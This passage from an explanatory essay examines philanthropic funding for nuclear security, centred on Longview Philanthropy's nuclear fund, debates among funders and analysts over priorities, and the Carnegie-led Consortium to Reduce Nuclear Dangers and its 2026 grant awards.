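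Doubts about extinction explain part of this. In the discussion that Rockwell started, Jackson Wagner guessed that access was the biggest obstacle. Effective altruists in the San Francisco area go to some of the same social events as researchers at the leading AI labs, but Wagner knew nobody at US Strategic Command or in China's missile forces. Robichaud considers the small number of decision-makers an advantage, but it helps only those who can reach them. Wagner also thought it unclear which policies would reduce the danger. Scrapping America's land-based missiles, for example, might make a war more destructive if those missiles would otherwise draw enemy warheads away from other targets.

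Ruhl has argued most persistently that the movement is missing an opportunity. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the film *Oppenheimer* cost three times as much as philanthropists would spend in a year on reducing nuclear risk. A Founders Pledge guide makes a similar comparison with the pay of three defense contractors' chief executives, who together took home more than $60 million in 2021. Like Robichaud's, these comparisons show only that the field is small.

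Ruhl's better argument is that funders neglect some kinds of work within the field. The largest nuclear wars would be disproportionately worse than limited ones, so much of the expected harm comes from the chance that a small war grows. Yet most funders try to prevent war, and few fund ways to contain one. He compares this to having traffic lights but no seatbelts. A hotline could help contain a war if leaders used it. When a US spy plane made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island in 2001, Chinese leaders didn't answer repeated American calls, and Ruhl would fund research into why. He calls the combination of high stakes and little funding a "philanthropic jackpot". Even so, he said in the forum session that he wouldn't argue for giving nuclear security more money than biosecurity.

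Todd has similar reservations. In May 2024 he wrote that this funding gap upset him more than any other, and he urged smaller donors to give Robichaud and his colleague Matthew Gentzel at least $3 million a year. He considered nuclear security more neglected by philanthropists than AI safety, biosecurity and factory farming, which each received hundreds of millions of dollars from them. But once he included government money, he thought it was about as neglected as biosecurity.

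But Todd wasn't sure that nuclear grants were better than grants for AI safety or biosecurity, and he didn't think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong to stay out. In 2022 he had guessed that a donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative did 1–10% as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, but more good than one to about 99% of charities. He expected nuclear work to appeal most to donors who were more skeptical about AI safety but thought the world underrated catastrophic risks.

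## What Longview asks donors to fund and how other funders responded

Robichaud wants donors to give more and to change what they fund. Much of the field still works on keeping nuclear weapons from new states and terrorists. He told Hear This Idea that these dangers are real, but that North Korea's use of a weapon or two would be devastating without threatening civilization. A major war between the United States and Russia or China, he said, might threaten it.

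The two sets of problems overlap, because a crisis over a new nuclear state can draw in an existing one. Toma expected in 2022 that the United States would probably join an Israeli war against Iran. Longview and Carnegie lead a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), the group still invited work on the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly where that spread could set off a wider arms race or entangle a great power. So Robichaud is changing priorities, and some of the older work would continue.

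### Research, dialogue and training

Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel manage Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, through which donors support nuclear grants. According to Longview's page for the fund, it pays for three kinds of work.

One kind of work Longview asks donors to fund is applied research, which means writing detailed proposals before anyone in power wants them, so that they are ready when the politics change. A good proposal may sit unused for years, as some of MacArthur's grantees found.

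The fund also supports talks between rival countries. Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1. Track 2 talks involve only people outside government, such as scientists and former advisers, and Track 1.5 talks mix them with officials. Robichaud says Track 2 meetings helped work out what a nuclear deal with Iran might look like when official relations were very bad. He admits such talks are hard to evaluate, partly because the participants agree to keep them secret.

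The third kind of work is training. Longview wants more people with technical knowledge in the government jobs where nuclear policy is made, which follows from Robichaud's belief that a few dozen officials matter most.

Longview currently focuses these grants mainly on how AI-enabled targeting, weapons in space and better missile defenses affect deterrence, and on what arms control could look like now that New START has expired. It also considers proposals on how to stop a war from escalating, on relations between NATO and Russia, and on how civilization could withstand a nuclear war.

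In the 2023 interview, Robichaud also hoped to change how societies regard nuclear weapons, for example through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans them and that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The fund's current priorities don't include public campaigns of that kind. Robichaud had complained in 2014 that the big foundations paid for no advocacy, but his own fund seems to pay for little of it.

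### The case of the cruise missile

Robichaud uses the nuclear-armed cruise missile to show what he hopes research can do. A cruise missile flies low and could be heading for any of several targets, so a country that detects a launch can't tell which one. If the same type of missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, the country also can't tell which warhead it is carrying.

Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war and Russia detects a few American cruise missiles. The missiles may be carrying conventional explosives to an air base, or they may be carrying nuclear warheads in a "decapitation" strike, meant to kill the leaders who could order retaliation. If the leaders wait, they may be killed before they can respond, but if they launch nuclear weapons and the missiles turn out to be conventional, they will have started a nuclear war.

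Russia has attacked Ukraine with many missiles of types that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and nobody has mistaken one for the start of a nuclear war. This is weak evidence about a war between two nuclear powers, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate by mistake.

Robichaud also worries about weapons that give leaders less time to decide or lead them to give more people the authority to launch. Precise, stealthy weapons can do both, because a country that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike has a reason to fire sooner or to let local commanders decide. He thinks missile defenses can have a similar effect, since a rival may fear that the defended side will strike first and then rely on its defenses to stop the retaliation. In his view, current American defenses are too limited to pose this threat, but interceptors in space might.

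Research could affect which weapons governments buy by showing lawmakers that an ambiguous missile's military value may not justify the danger it adds. It could also improve early warning systems, the radars, satellites and computers that leaders use to tell whether they are under attack. Robichaud says the American system was built in layers on top of old equipment, and that its builders traded reliability against cost, speed and usefulness in conventional war. He thinks a much more reliable system would cost only a little more, but that legislators won't ask for one unless they know about the problem.

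The United States can't redesign the Russian and Chinese systems, but if its planners knew where those systems were unreliable, they could avoid actions that might look like a nuclear attack. Funding research into this is a plausible and fairly cheap way to reduce risk. Its main weakness is that outsiders may struggle to learn about closely guarded foreign systems, and knowing a rival's blind spots would also help anyone planning to attack it. The Consortium evidently recognizes the second problem, because it asks applicants who want to improve monitoring to explain why more transparency would lower the risk.

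### Longview's budget

In 2022, Longview Philanthropy announced a fairly large first grant of $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington policy group. Most of the money was for developing and promoting weapons purchasing and deployment choices that would make a conflict less likely to turn nuclear. Smaller amounts paid for a fellowship for new staff and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons. Longview liked the group's proposals and its connections in the American security establishment.

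In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. The $10 million in Longview's announcement is a rough guide to its larger plans. Benjamin Todd later wrote that about $10 million a year was supposed to come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

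Longview had entered the field because one large donor was leaving, but it lost most of its own expected budget for nuclear grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022, two months after Robichaud joined full time. In 2023 it had only about $500,000 for these grants, one-twentieth of the planned amount. In May 2024, when Todd appealed for $3 million a year, Longview had less than $1 million on hand.

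Longview Philanthropy also reported several small grants from its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is separate from its nuclear fund and also supports work on AI and biosecurity. In 2023 the fund gave $52,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for research on escalation and $20,000 for a project on bias in nuclear decisions. In 2024 it gave $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks to promote non-nuclear deterrence and $50,000 to Pacific Forum, which organized unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. The four grants total $332,000, although Longview's nuclear fund or its partners added money to some of the projects.

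By 2026, Longview Philanthropy's nuclear program had grown to four full-time grantmakers and had made more than 50 grants. Its web page doesn't give the grants' total value, and the number alone isn't enough to tell whether Longview ever reached the scale it planned in 2022.

Longview has also tried to recruit other donors. In a late 2025 post, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy said its nuclear team had held a summit for philanthropists, including signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Emma Belcher, the head of Ploughshares, an older nuclear funder, took part in the October meeting, according to Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). If such meetings bring in new donors, they could matter more than any single grant, but Longview didn't say how much money followed.

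### What donors can learn about the grants

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum have asked where the nuclear fund's money goes. One had looked into the fund but struggled to find out whom it supported and how its grants were meant to reduce risk.

Longview has become less open to small donors. In 2024 it described its nuclear fund as public, but by late 2025 it listed the fund among its private funds, which it offers to people who give more than $100,000. It sends reports on those funds to the donors instead of publishing them. Longview says this lets it support riskier or confidential projects.

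Confidentiality is reasonable for some of this work, since a Chinese expert may refuse to attend a private meeting if an American funder advertises it. It is harder to see why a fellowship or a published report should be confidential. Donors can get a partial idea of Longview's judgment from the Consortium's awards, which are public, but they have to trust Longview on much of the rest.

Giving What We Can lists Longview's nuclear fund on its donation platform but doesn't recommend it. It used to recommend funds whose managers tried to measure their impact, and the nuclear fund would have qualified. It then limited its recommendations to funds run by grantmakers it had examined in its 2023 investigations, which didn't cover Longview's nuclear grantmaking. The lack of a recommendation therefore isn't evidence that the fund's grants are bad, but donors can't rely on Giving What We Can to have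 evaluated the fund for them.

### What older hands in the field wanted

After MacArthur's decision, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon wrote *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, an appeal for another large donor to take the foundation's place. He argued that big problems rarely go away, so they need steady management. He pointed out that homelessness, which MacArthur turned to next, would persist just as the fissile material problem had.

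Krepon counted every year without a nuclear catastrophe as a success for the funders, which is too generous because it would credit good and bad grants equally. He also had a personal stake, because MacArthur had supported his book and the Stimson Center, where he had spent much of his career. But his appeal doesn't depend on this measure. Expertise takes many years to build, and a funder that expects to solve the problem within five years will probably leave before the experts it trained can help.

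Toma wanted more than a replacement. She thought nuclear policy changes only when someone has the political power to change it, and that the field had hardly tried to build that power. She urged donors to pay for lobbying, political action committees (groups that raise money for election campaigns), public relations and mass campaigns. She knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that did lobbying or campaign funding, and in 15 years she had seen the field hire a public relations firm once, to help win ratification of New START. Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2020, more than a quarter of what philanthropists were giving to the whole nuclear field, though its lobbying was on defense in general.

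She thought donors avoid this work because gifts for lobbying and campaigns aren't tax-deductible in the United States, and because nobody can prove why a politician voted a certain way. Her example of a donor who understood political power was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX failed five months after she wrote, but that doesn't affect her argument.

Some evidence supports that argument. Vasco Grilo still found lobbying impressively cost-effective after cutting the estimate by 99%, and Robichaud himself cites the treaty that restricted nuclear tests as a response to public concern. Longview's emphasis on research, private talks and training therefore leaves out a method that has worked at least once. Longview's approach does have the advantage of not depending on a mass movement, which nobody has managed to revive since the 1980s.

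Toma also warned new funders not to discount the field's existing work. A donor excited by AI or space weapons might pay to build expertise that already exists, and she thought it much harder to recreate a field than to find out which parts of it work. Longview is less patient, complaining in the fund description it wrote for Giving What We Can that nonprofits are "chasing an array of nonproliferation and disarmament goals" when they have less money and ought to set strict priorities.

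In practice they agree on a good deal. Toma thought that some groups should merge or close, and she criticized funders who keep a favorite grantee alive with too little money to do its job well. She also named the Council on Strategic Risks, which received Longview's first grant, as one of the field's more creative groups. They differ on how confident a funder should be about which approach will work. Toma wanted funders to support varied approaches, including some they didn't fully agree with, and MacArthur's experience with a single ambitious goal supports her view. But a small fund that tries to support everything will give each group too little, which is the practice she criticized, so Longview probably has to be choosier than MacArthur was.

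### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

The largest joint response from funders came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium whose members would provide up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The other members were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens (which runs a nuclear risk program called Open Nuclear Network) and an anonymous donor. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* explains that Carnegie coordinates the group, but each member decides which grants to make.

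In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Robichaud said that people might look back on the commitment as the moment when the field "was revitalized". The sum is modest compared with what the field lost. Spread over two years, it comes to $5.1 million a year, about a third of MacArthur's annual average.

Some of this money also came from an existing budget. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced 20 nuclear grants of at least $300,000 each at the same time as the Consortium's first awards, and eight of them came from the joint call. Carnegie therefore seems to have supplied at least $2.4 million of the first round, so adding the Consortium's total to Carnegie's would count that money twice.

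The members announced 12 awards totaling $5.44 million on January 29, 2026. The amounts below come from Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Tools for deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 |
| New America | Restoring deterrence after it fails | $650,000 |
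| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Whether inspectors could verify the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modeling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear program from public sources | $473,500 |
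| Search for Common Ground | Modeling ways to reduce nuclear dangers | $450,000 |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels and arms control between nuclear rivals | $440,000 |
| Perry World House | Confidence-building between the United States and China | $385,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Deterring Russia during a crisis in two regions | $317,500 |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modeling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 |
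| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Common goals for China and the West | $190,000 |

Longview backed ten of the 12, all except Inter Mediate and Search for Common Ground. The list closely matches Robichaud's priorities. Most of the projects concern the great powers, a quarter of the money went to three projects about space, and no title mentions terrorism. Although the members had encouraged newcomers to apply and Robichaud had hoped for "a new wave of expertise", most of the recipients are established institutions. That seems closer to Toma's advice to use what the field already has.

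### What the unfunded applications show

The Consortium received nearly 500 applications, and about one in 40 succeeded. That alone isn't strong evidence of need, because applying was easy. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) required a concept note of at most 1,000 words and a short form for a first application. Applicants could submit several and didn't need experience in nuclear policy.

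A better indication is Longview's statement that the $5.4 million in awards came from more than $68 million in promising proposals. Since nobody could request more than $750,000, reviewers must have considered at least 91 proposals promising. Funding them all over two years would cost about $34 million a year, three-quarters of what Longview thinks philanthropists now give to the whole field. Evidently, many people want to do this work and can't get the money from this group.

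It is less clear that the work would be worth paying for. Longview itself calls it "promising", and Longview is raising money for these grants. Some rejected applicants may have found funding elsewhere, and others may have designed a project only because a call was open. The Consortium also had up to $4.8 million of its launch money left after the first round, so it could have made more awards then but chose to wait.

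Another donor would need to know how good the thirteenth project was, which the number of applications doesn't show. Another $450,000, roughly the size of an average award, would achieve almost as much as the last grant if the thirteenth project was nearly as good as the twelfth, but little if quality fell sharply after the first dozen.

The second funding call offered small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and large ones of up to $1 million. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish group, joined as a new member. Applicants had to name the people they hoped to influence and say what those people might do differently. The members gave low priority to general awareness campaigns and to meetings whose organizers couldn't specify "measurable changes" in policy or practice.

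These questions are sensible, but they could count against the private talks Robichaud values, because the results of such talks are often secret and take years to appear. He thought MacArthur's board had judged nuclear work by an unsuitable standard, and the Consortium could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale if it applies these questions too strictly. The call closed on May 29, 2026. The members expected to announce their decisions in late fall or winter, and no awards had appeared by early December.
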